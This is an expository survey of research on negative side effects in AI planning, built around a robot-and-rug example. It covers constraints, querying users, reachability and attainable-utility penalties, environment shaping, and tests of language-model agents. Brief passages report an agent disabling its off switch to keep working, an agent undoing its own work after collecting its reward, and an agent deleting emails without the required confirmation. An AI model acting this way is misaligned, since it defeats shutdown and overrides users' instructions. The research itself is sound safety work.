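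Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example of each kind. A robot may observe that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are undesirable, so it needs to learn what people value. Self-driving cars in Boston had the opposite problem when they stopped for seagulls that wouldn't leave the road. Their objective of not hitting obstacles was fine, but they lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Engineers later added that information.

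*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) traces side effects to incomplete reward functions, the formulas that score what a robot does. In its method, the robot asks people for feedback in selected states and learns to use a state's features to predict how bad a side effect will be. The method suits harms that the robot's model represents but its reward function doesn't penalize.

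Feedback could also help a little when the rug is missing from the model. If the owner objected each time the robot crossed the rug, the robot could learn a penalty for squares 1, 2 and 3, which its model does include, and would then take the long way. But it would keep avoiding those squares even after someone moved the rug, or when the rug was already dirty and crossing it would do no further harm.

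An agent can lose a prohibition it once had. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) studies agents that continue a long task from a shortened summary of their instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent not to change, send or delete any email before getting confirmation. The summary omitted this instruction, and the agent deleted three messages. The agent could already represent messages and their deletion, so it needed the missing instruction rather than a better description of the mailbox.

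An agent may have all the relevant facts and still not use them when it plans. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) first asked nine language models whether single household actions were safe, such as putting a metal object in a microwave. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 99.2% of the unsafe actions. The models then had to plan whole tasks in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards, all described in text. Gemini 3 Pro's plans were both safe and successful in 78.19% of these tasks, and no other model reached 65%. Some of the shortfall may come from plans that didn't achieve the task. The rest resembles the failure of Dennett's robot R1, which had a record of the bomb's location but didn't use it.

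### A classification from 2020

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had sorted side effects by four properties in 2019. The 2020 article with Kamar extended the list to seven. Here is how they apply to the rug:

| Property | Possible values | The dirty rug |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | Mild, for most rugs |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Reversible, if someone can clean it |
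| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable, at a cost of two extra moves |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common, since it happens on every trip from 0 to 4 |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | Certain, while the wheels are dirty |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | None, because the robot senses only positions |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | Doesn't prevent it |

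The last two rows show why a dirty rug can go unnoticed for so long. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, while the others are usually hard to identify at design time. In their example of a robot that dirties a rug as it pushes a box, the harm is common if rugs cover most of the floor.

The other properties affect what a designer should do. If every road to a destination has puddles, a self-driving car can't avoid splashing people altogether, so someone has to decide how much delay to accept to splash them less. Splashing probably isn't serious enough to justify suspending the service, as failing to recognize a construction worker's hand signals would be, so the car has to adapt while it stays in use. But the classification doesn't by itself indicate which repair to make, because it covers both harms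 that are missing from the model and harms that merely lack a penalty. Most of the methods the article reviews assume that the agent's description of the state is good enough to show the harm.

### Leaving out outcomes on purpose

The damage from an unnoticed omission is hard to measure. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, avoided this problem by starting with a full model and deliberately removing parts of it. In their full models, an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability. A *reduced model* keeps only some of these outcomes, which makes planning faster.

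Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a robot on a pavement beside a street. The robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 2% chance when it moves slowly. A model that ignores sliding gives the robot no reason to slow down. If the robot does slide, its plan contains no action for that situation, so it has to stop in the street and work out a new plan. They counted a side effect each time an agent had to replan in a risky state like this.

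They compared three reduced models. The first kept only the most likely outcome of each action, and the second kept two. The third normally kept only the most likely outcome but switched to the full model wherever the estimated chance of reaching a risky state was at least 25%. They tested these on charging a parked electric car, driving round a racetrack and sailing in changing winds, with 100 trials for each result. The table gives the lowest and highest average number of side effects in each group of problems:

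| Problems | Most likely outcome only | Two outcomes | Full detail near risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging (4 versions) | 11.9–19.9 | 6.6–12.1 | 0 |
| Racetrack (6 tracks) | 20.8–28.0 | 0–16.3 | 0–17.0 |
| Sailing (6 problems) | 9.6–52.9 | 11.6–33.2 | 0–13.3 |

Putting the detail near the risks usually worked best, though keeping two outcomes everywhere did better on two of the racetracks. In two of the sailing problems, keeping two outcomes led to more side effects than keeping one (33.2 compared with 9.6 in one case). A more detailed model isn't necessarily safer if the detail is in the wrong place.

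The third model also kept most of the savings in planning time. On one racetrack, it cut planning time by 99.59%, and the resulting plans were only 0.26% worse than the best possible ones. For car charging, it cut planning time by 21% to 46%.

These experiments cover an easier kind of omission than leaving out the rug. The reduced models left out outcomes but kept the full vocabulary, so an agent could recognize that it was in an unexpected state. People had also specified which features made a state risky. Without that information, there would have been no basis for choosing where to add detail in the third model.

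### When leaving things out does no harm

Researchers have identified conditions under which states can be merged without making the agent perform worse at its task. One of the strictest, *bisimulation*, allows two states to be merged only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same merged states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of cleaning dishes, where a model can track where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper. Other conditions are looser. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five kinds of φ, ranging from one that preserves the immediate results of every action to one that preserves only the best action.

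Abel and colleagues proved that nearly identical states are often safe to merge too. Suppose the long-run values of each action in any two merged states differ by at most ε. If each reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, it loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

by planning in the simplified problem. If ε is 0, it loses nothing. But the guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 800ε, while no agent could lose more than 20 in total, so the formula is informative only when ε is below 0.025.

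All these results depend on what the reward includes, so an omission can be proved harmless only after someone has decided what counts as harm. If the reward penalizes only the number of moves on the ring, φ is a perfect bisimulation and the ring model omits nothing that matters, because the state of the rug affects neither the reward nor the robot's position. If the reward also penalizes harm to the rug, φ merges states that call for different actions, since the robot should go counterclockwise if the rug is clean and clockwise if it is already dirty.

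People leave things out when they plan, and it generally serves them well. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of obstacles that mattered for choosing a good route. In a later experiment, people tended to remember these obstacles even when the obstacles were far from the best path. The mazes tested only relevance to the goal, since the dot couldn't damage the obstacles that blocked its way.

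Ho and colleagues define the value of a simplified model as the usefulness of the resulting plan minus a penalty for the model's complexity. They measure usefulness by what happens in the real task, so a plan for pulling out a coffee table scores low if the person ignored the couch behind them and stumbles over it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to overtaking. A driver can safely ignore a parked car, but ignoring a car in the passing lane could lead to a crash.

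The same calculation can justify leaving the rug out of the model. Suppose one home in twenty has a clean rug on the short route, and the harm is again 5. A robot that always goes clockwise has an average total of moves and harm of 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 4.25. A robot with a correct model of the rug goes the long way only where there is one, averaging 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 4.1. The better model saves the equivalent of 0.15 of a move per trip, which may not be worth the effort of building and updating it. If the harm is 1,000, the averages are 54 and 4.1, and leaving out the rug is a serious mistake.

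Designers can't model everything, because each added fluent multiplies the number of states. Ho and colleagues recall a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a perfectly detailed map must be as large as the country. So designers have to estimate how likely and how serious each possible harm is, and they tend to base those estimates on the places they know. A designer who had only seen people sleep in beds might well have put the chance of a vacuum cleaner reaching a sleeper's hair at zero.

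## How can an agent avoid damage its model does not show?

Designers can't foresee every harm, but they can add general safeguards, such as forbidding a planner to change certain things, requiring it to ask first, or penalizing it for closing off options. Most of these methods rely on the model's predictions. They help when the model predicts that a plan will dirty a rug and the goal doesn't mention rugs, but they help much less when the model leaves out the dirt.

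### Rules that outrank the goal

A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files that have no backup. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, used this example to argue that planners need explicit protection against doing harm. (The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being.) They proposed two kinds of constraint:

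- *dont-disturb(C)* means that no step of the plan may make C false for anything it was true of at the start. This outranks the goal, so the agent refuses a request that it can't carry out in any other way.
- *restore(C)* allows C to become false along the way, but the agent should make it true again by the end. The goal outranks this constraint.

Neither constraint requires the agent to improve anything. If a user wants certain files kept private and one of them is already readable, the agent can leave that file as it is. A plan that changes nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can't contradict each other.

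Suppose the constraint is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting paper.tex to free up space. Before adding an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

| Response | When the planner can use it | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing | Not possible: the file exists |
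| Confront | The effect happens only under a condition that the planner can prevent | Not possible: deletion has no such condition |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way | Possible: copy the file to tape first |
| Refuse | Always | Possible: find another way to free up space |

For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. To print a compressed file, for example, it uncompresses the file, prints it and compresses it again. Weld and Etzioni admit that, because the planner ignores tidiness at first, it may choose an action whose mess it can't undo, even if a tidier action was available.

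Both constraints work on the ring if the model has a fluent for the rug's cleanness and the tow actions list their effect on it. With dont-disturb, the planner goes counterclockwise. With restore, a planner that first minimizes moves chooses the four clockwise tows, then searches for a way to clean the rug. If the robot can't vacuum, the planner leaves the rug dirty.

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, and that every action description lists everything the action changes. If the descriptions of the tow actions leave out their effect on cleanness, the planner finds no conflict with the dont-disturb constraint and sends the robot across the rug.

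### What is a question worth?

The user of Weld and Etzioni's planner must think of each constraint in advance. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks the user for permission instead. The agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones unchanged until the user gives permission.

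In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve moving a box, which might contain something fragile, or opening a door. Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which features could affect its choice. It never asks about one of the boxes, because the best plan wouldn't move that box whatever the user said about the other features.

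The robot may be allowed only one question, about at most k features. For each possible question, it works out how much better another question could have turned out in the worst case. It asks the question for which this difference, the *maximum regret*, is smallest. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. Their method always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and found it faster. They also compared it with a simpler method that built its question step by step without revising earlier choices. Their method's advantage over this one was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four of them.

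The ring gives a simple way to calculate what a question is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner cares about the rug, in which case dirtying it does as much harm as five moves:

| What the robot does | Cost if the rug matters | Cost if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short way | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Takes the long way | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks, then chooses | 6 | 4 | 5 |

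Without asking, the robot's best plan takes 6 moves, so asking can save at most one move. If asking would bother the owner more than one extra move would, the robot should take the long way without asking.

More generally, if p is the chance that the rug matters, the average loss is 4 + 5p for the short way and 4 + 2p for asking first. The question is worth the smaller of 3p and 2 − 2p. This value peaks at 1.2 when p is 0.4 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A larger harm can raise the value of the question, but never above 2, because the robot can always avoid the harm by making two extra moves.

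Sometimes the agent has no plan that it knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* extends Zhang, Durfee and Singh's approach to this case. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops work. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this unsuitable for jobs where some side effects are unavoidable and the agent should just keep them small.

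In both papers, the agent is unsure what the user wants. The 2018 method assumes that the agent has a complete model of what its actions do. If the model lists no effect on cleanness for the tow actions on the ring, then no plan seems to change the rug, so the robot has no reason to ask about it. It would drive across the rug without asking, even if it were allowed unlimited questions.

### Penalizing lost options

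*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes avoiding side effects as a version of the frame problem. An action can have many effects, and a designer can't practically penalize each bad one separately. Some researchers have therefore looked for a single penalty that covers disruption in general.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Let R(x;y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, where each action has a definite outcome, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

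d(s;s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′;y) − R(s;y), 0)

The sum is over every state y in the model, and |S| is the number of states. The agent's task reward falls by β times d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the ring model includes the rug's cleanness and the correct effects of towing, but the robot has no way to clean. The model has 20 states, because there are ten positions and the rug can be clean or dirty. From square 0 with a clean rug, the robot can reach 17 of them. It can't reach the three in which it is standing on a clean rug, because its wheels would dirty the rug. After the first clockwise tow, it can reach only the ten states with a dirty rug. It has lost seven of the 20 states, so the penalty is 0.35β. The long way takes two more moves, so the robot chooses it if β is more than about 5.7, even though nobody has told it to keep the rug clean.

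The choice of baseline turns out to matter a great deal:

| Baseline state | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent prevents changes that others make | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks |
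| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Doing nothing may itself be harmful | Letting go of the steering wheel would crash the car, so a driving agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in it |

In small simulated worlds, Krakovna and colleagues found that their penalty avoided the first two problems when it used the third baseline and the comparison included delayed effects. They left the weakness shown by the coffee example for later work.

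Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure lost options by goals instead of states. They observe that an agent which stays able to pursue arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has told it what that is. In the version that Turner and colleagues used in 2020, the agent maximizes

R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

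where R is the reward for the task, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could go on to earn if it pursued the i-th of n other goals. The weight λ plays the same part as β.

This formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains can discourage useful improvements, but it sometimes matters for safety. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent could keep working by disabling its off switch. With the second baseline in the table, agents disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losing options, but not when they were penalized for any change.

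Relative reachability is too slow for anything much larger than a small grid, because it compares every pair of states. It also covers only the states in the model. The original ring model has ten states, and the robot can get from each of them to every other, whichever route it takes. Both routes therefore have a penalty of zero, and the robot goes over the rug however high β is.

### Keeping options open for others

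An agent can keep all its own options and still take away someone else's. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can reach it again, but shorter people can't. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use this example to explain why their planner considers what other agents will be able to do after it has finished. It works with STRIPS-style models and has three settings:

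- A *fluent-preserving* plan changes as few fluents as possible, apart from those in the goal.
- A *goal-preserving* plan leaves other agents able to achieve as many as possible of the goals on a given list.
- A *policy-preserving* plan leaves as many as possible of their existing plans still workable, so that they don't have to find new ones.

In one test problem, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to get to a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean at most three squares, and if it chooses the right ones, it blocks only one goal.

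To find such a plan, Klassen and colleagues turn the problem into a larger one that an ordinary planner can solve. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner saves the state. It then looks for a way to achieve each of the animals' goals from there, restoring the saved state after each one, and adds a penalty for every goal it leaves unachieved. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore begins with the truck plan that blocks the fewest goals.

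Here are three of their results, including two from problems adapted from planning competitions:

| Problem | Goals blocked by an ordinary plan | By a fluent-preserving plan | By a goal-preserving plan | Planning time, ordinary and goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals (3 goals) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s and 38.0 s |
| Floor tiles, first version (2 goals) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 s and 56.4 s |
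| Storage, third version (4 goals) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s and 16.2 s |

Minimizing changes doesn't reliably prevent harm. In the truck problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 fluents instead of 17 but still blocked every animal. In the floor-tile problem, the fluent-preserving plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The goal-preserving plans did better, but they took far longer to find, and someone had to list the other agents and their possible goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals could make things worse for someone whose goals aren't listed. Their method also assumes that the other agents wait until the robot finishes.

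They also recognize that the model must be detailed enough to distinguish, for example, a broken vase from an intact one. They suggest that planning researchers have paid little attention to side effects partly because people write planning models by hand for particular tasks, and these models often lack the vocabulary to describe such effects. Models learned from data may have much larger vocabularies. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals could then become an important problem for symbolic planners too. A planner with a large vocabulary would at least predict more of the side effects, so a method like this one could find them.

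### Feedback, or a sheet over the rug

The people around an agent often know things that its model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes two complementary ways to use this knowledge. The user can give the agent feedback or change the surroundings so that the agent does less harm.

An agent can learn from feedback a penalty for what it did. In an approach that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, it needs to observe only the penalty, not the harm. The task still comes first, and the user sets a *slack*, which limits how much worse the agent may do at its task to reduce side effects. On the ring, a robot with a slack of one move would keep crossing the rug however much the owner complained, because the other route takes two more moves.

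Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, study the second way. Their main example is close to the ring: a robot pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug that its model doesn't include. The method has these steps:

1. The robot plans as usual and shows the user a few sample routes.
2. The user estimates the harm and chooses a change to the room, such as covering the rug, for which the reduction in harm minus the cost of the change is largest.
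3. The robot plans again. If the change has made its task too slow, or hasn't reduced the harm, the user undoes it and tries another.

A protective sheet costs 0.2 per square in the simulation, and removing the rug costs 0.4. Covering the three squares of rug on the ring would therefore cost 0.6. The first clockwise trip would then cost 4.6 in total, compared with 6 for the long way round, and every later trip would cost 4.

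The robot's model needs no changes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that if the user changes only features that the robot's plan doesn't depend on, the plan stays the same. Because of the gap in the ring model, the robot goes clockwise whether or not there is a rug, so the owner can roll up the rug and be sure that the robot won't choose another route and damage something else. A user who sees the planned route and knows about the dirty wheels can also act before the first trip, whereas feedback usually comes after some damage.

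In a simulated room of 15 by 15 squares with 24 possible changes, five sample routes were enough to choose a change that prevented the side effects. Feedback worked less well. A robot that avoided only the exact actions people had rejected did no better than one with no feedback, because it replaced a rejected action with another that was just as bad. It improved when it learned to predict which other actions people would reject.

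Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about a household robot with minor side effects, such as spraying water on the wall while cleaning the floor. Of 180 people who gave usable answers, 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet, and 64% of those would pay $10 for one. The robot was imaginary, so people might be less patient with a real one. The method also needs someone who is free to rearrange the agent's surroundings, and its designers intend it only for harms that don't threaten anyone's safety.

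### Which omissions can these methods handle?

The constraints, questions and penalties all depend on what the model predicts, so they tend to fail in the same cases. The table applies them to the ring, along with feedback and changes to the room:

| What is missing from the model | Constraints, questions and penalties | Feedback | Changing the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a reason to care: the model predicts a dirty rug | They work: the robot asks or takes the long way | The robot learns a penalty for dirtying the rug | The owner covers the rug |
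| A fact: nobody listed where the rug lies | No help: the planner assumes a bare floor | The robot learns to avoid squares 1, 2 and 3 | The owner covers the rug |
| An effect: towing doesn't change cleanness | No help: the planner predicts that the rug stays clean | The robot learns to avoid squares 1, 2 and 3 | The owner covers the rug |
| A precondition: the rug has to lie flat | No help: the planner expects the tow to work | The robot learns to avoid squares 1, 2 and 3 | The owner flattens the rug |
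| A word for the rug | No help: nobody can state the constraint or the question, and the penalty is zero | The robot learns to avoid squares 1, 2 and 3 | The owner covers the rug |

Local closed-world statements make a missing fact easier to deal with, because the agent can recognize that it has no complete list of rugs and go and look. Otherwise, the first group of methods deals only with the top row, where the model is right and the goal is incomplete.

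### What if the model has no word for the harm?

An agent can't ask about something, or penalize itself for changing it, if its model can't represent it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein raise this objection to earlier methods that learn from people, which assume that the agent's state description already includes everything it needs to avoid harm. But a designer who knew to include the rug in that description would probably have included the dirt as well.

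A designer can apply the penalty to raw observations, such as camera images, instead of a list of chosen fluents. Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent earned reward for tasks such as removing red cells, but it could also wreck patterns of green cells, which the reward didn't cover. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the surrounding 25 by 25 cells into a single number. The penalty then used that number as its only "other goal", although nobody had chosen what the number should represent.

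The agent did between 28% and about 75% as much damage to the green cells as the same learning algorithm did without a penalty, depending on which of four tasks it had. It earned more reward than the unpenalized agent on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. These are good results for a method with no explicit term for green cells. But the agent could see the cells, whereas the robot on the ring senses only positions. The agent also learned by trial and error over millions of steps, and Turner and colleagues point out that it could still make serious mistakes during training.

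An agent that works from images needs no modeller to list its fluents, but compressing those images can still remove the part that shows the harm. When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random way of reducing each view to a number, the penalty prevented far less damage on three of the four tasks.

Feedback after the event is another way around the objection, because a robot with no word for the rug can still learn to avoid squares 1, 2 and 3. But it will also avoid them on days without a rug, when the detour is unnecessary. Suppose the owner puts the rug out on half of all days. The short, clockwise route then does 2.5 units of harm per trip on average. Counting moves and harm together, the robot learns that this route averages 6.5 and the long one 6, so it always takes the long one. A robot that could tell whether the rug was there would average 5. Without a word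 for the rug, the robot therefore makes one extra move per trip on average, which is also what a question was worth when the robot didn't know whether the owner cared.

An agent can also choose a safe default unless it has a good reason to do something else. Its model doesn't have to represent the harm, but the default must really be safe, and too much caution makes the agent useless. In SafeLife, raising the penalty somewhat made the agent more careful, but raising it further made the agent stop moving.

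Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility penalty to agents built on language models and adjust its weight automatically. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. After each action, its weight λ changes to

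λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the harm that someone observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful action and slightly less cautious after a harmless one. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of harm stayed close to the chosen target.

The formula counts only harm that somebody detects. If nobody looks at the rug, ℓ is 0 after every trip, so λ keeps falling and the robot becomes less cautious even as the rug gets dirtier.

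## Do agents built on language models have these problems?

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about rugs, air ducts and dirty wheels, so it can mention these things without anyone first giving it a vocabulary. How much this helps an agent depends on how the agent uses the language model. Some agents use it as the planner, so it works out the effects of actions in text. In others, it writes a formal task model, which an ordinary planner then searches.

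In the ring example, a language model that plans in text might write "the rug is now dirty" after the first clockwise tow, even if nobody had described that effect. If the language model instead writes a task model for a planner to search, the planner can account for the dirt only if the language model included that effect.

### Keeping track of a state in text

STRIPS keeps every fact that an action doesn't mention by copying its list of facts into the next state. A language model has no such rule built in, so when it describes the state after an action, an old fact persists only if the model writes it again or recovers it from earlier text.

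Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, turn this into a fixed procedure, in which a language model carries out every step:

1. It extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text of a problem.
2. For each action in turn, it checks the preconditions and writes out the new state of every object. Each action gets its own prompt.
3. It compares the final state with the question.

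The prompts in the second step include a handwritten description of each action's preconditions and effects. The language model therefore only has to apply these descriptions correctly, not discover what the actions do.

Wu and Liu tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which all date from 2024. On short problems about stacking blocks, with at most five actions, all three scored 100% with the procedure. GPT-4o had scored between 89% and 97% when asked directly. The results were more mixed on problems with up to 19 actions:

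| Problems and type of question | Language model | Asked directly | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mystery", effects of actions | GPT-4o | 45.5% | 91.3% |
| "Mystery", effects of actions | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2% | 100% |
| Crates and trucks, whole state | GPT-4o | 73.7% | 94.7% |
| Moving between connected places, whole state | GPT-4o | 80% | 53.3% |
| "Grippers", effects of actions | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 59.6% |

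Wu and Liu suspect that GPT-4o did worse on the connected places because the initial state contained a very long list of connections. They also found and corrected many wrong answers in the test's answer key, but others may remain, so small differences between scores may not mean much.

Writing out the whole state after each action also risks copying errors. Suppose a language model copies each fact correctly 99.9% of the time and the state has 50 facts. Over 19 actions it copies 950 facts, and if the errors are independent, the chance of making none is 0.999⁹⁵⁰, or about 39%.

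### Old names for new mistakes

Wu and Liu sorted the mistakes they saw under the names of three classical problems:

| Problem | What the language model did |
|---|---|
| Frame | Changed the recorded state of objects that the action didn't affect, or failed to update ones that it did |
| Ramification | Moved a block off another one, but didn't record that the lower block was now clear |
| Qualification | Didn't recognise that the stated preconditions were met, or added preconditions of its own |

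These names fit the models' errors only loosely. McCarthy and Hayes's proof about the telephone call lacked a premise, whereas these prompts described the actions and the language models misapplied the descriptions. Adding preconditions is almost the reverse of the qualification problem, because a puzzle's listed conditions are complete by definition. In a real kitchen, allowing for unlisted conditions would often be useful.

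Wu and Liu acknowledge that all their tests use "toy" domains. They argue that a language model that can't track effects reliably in these domains is even less likely to do so in the real world. That seems right for effects that the description states, but the tests don't show whether a language model would notice an effect that the description leaves out.

### When the written state goes wrong

An agent that keeps a written record of the world's state can choose actions that make sense given that record even when the record is wrong. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built three simulated environments in which they could compare the agent's written state with the true one after every step. In one, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had five rooms, containers and items to track, and never when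 it had 20 or more.

Song and Cai then looked at failed runs near the point where success dropped. In 71% to 78% of these, depending on the environment and the language model, the accuracy of the written state had fallen below 50% before the agent first attempted an impossible action. The median gap between the two events was two steps.

They conclude that stronger language models reach this point later, but their figures don't show a clear pattern. The drop came at a size of about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o. These are older models, so the exact limits probably matter less than the order in which the failures appeared.

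*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests whether an agent acts on its reasoning or its history when the two disagree. The history records whether a file is locked, and the agent, built on a small Qwen language model, decides whether to move it. In one set of paired histories, the agent moved the file in 4 pairs when it was locked and in 37 when it was unlocked. The researchers then gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. With the file still recorded as locked in the history, the agent moved it in 39 pairs, using the mistaken reasoning as its task model.

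An agent could correct such mistakes by inspecting the current state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave language models 50 tasks in plain language and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. When the models had to return a complete plan at once, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted one step at a time and could inspect the state at any time, none solved more than 40%.

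Acting step by step shouldn't have been harder, because an agent could have fetched the same description, made the same plan and carried it out. But the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it. Each action returned only an acknowledgement, so an agent that didn't inspect the state was relying on its own prediction of it. Most failed runs ended when an agent tried an action whose preconditions weren't met.

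### Hazards that the instructions don't mention

These experiments mostly test whether agents keep track of effects that someone has described. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested effects that nobody had pointed out. They gave language models 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 kinds of object. The prompt listed the objects and each action's preconditions and effects, and the simulator also tracked hazards such as contamination.

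In one example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. It can carry out every step, but the salad is now contaminated. Lu and colleagues call this a *latent failure*, because nothing stops the plan or produces an error message. They found three main causes:

- The language model didn't follow a change from one object to another, as with the chicken and the salad. This is close to the ramification problem.
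- It skipped a condition that recipes take for granted, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it. This is close to the qualification problem.
- It finished the dish and left the oven on or the fridge open, which are side effects that the goal doesn't mention.

Lu and colleagues ran the experiments in March 2026. They also tried two ways of prompting for more care. One had the language model review its finished draft, and the other had it predict and check the effects of each step while planning. The table gives the number of plans, out of 100, with at least one latent failure:

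| Language model | Ordinary prompt | Review of the finished plan | Check at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 |

Lu and colleagues favour checking at each step. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this was much better than a single review at preventing impossible actions, but the two methods worked about equally well for latent failures.

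Both improved prompts mention raw meat, unwashed hands and produce, and appliances left on, which are most of the hazards the simulator counts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also allowed more reasoning when checking each step than they were with the ordinary prompt. The results therefore show that reminders help, but not how often a language model would notice a hazard no one had listed.

A further test tried the two parts of the step-by-step prompt separately. When GPT-5.4 only tracked the state more carefully, the average number of impossible actions per plan fell from 1.75 to 0.69. Latent failures stayed at about 1.1, evidently because careful tracking doesn't reveal an effect that the model never included in the state. When it only checked for hazards, latent failures fell to 0.55.

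Feedback from the simulator didn't help with latent failures either. When GPT-5.4 received an update after every step, impossible actions fell to just 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98. The updates revealed unmet preconditions but not contamination, just as the position sensor on the ring doesn't detect a dirty rug. Lu and colleagues think the agent's extra actions to recover from errors also created more chances to contaminate something.

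### Having the knowledge and using it

The language models surely had the knowledge that raw chicken contaminates a chopping board. The same gap between having knowledge and using it appears with a precondition in a popular question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many language models have answered "walk" because the distance is short, although the car has to be there too.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 language models on 100 questions with a hidden condition of this kind. Each question was paired with a similar one in which the condition didn't apply, so the obvious answer was right. The pairs expose models that get the original questions right merely by preferring the cautious answer. Llama-4, for example, answered 79% of the original questions correctly but only 51% of the others. Seven of the 14 models, including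 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were clearly biased towards finding a condition, and two were biased towards missing one.

Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two open language models to detect whether the hidden condition applied. It was 94.5% accurate for one model and 88.0% for the other. They conclude that the language models represent the condition but don't always use it in the answer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the paired questions are worded differently and the classifier may partly have detected that difference.

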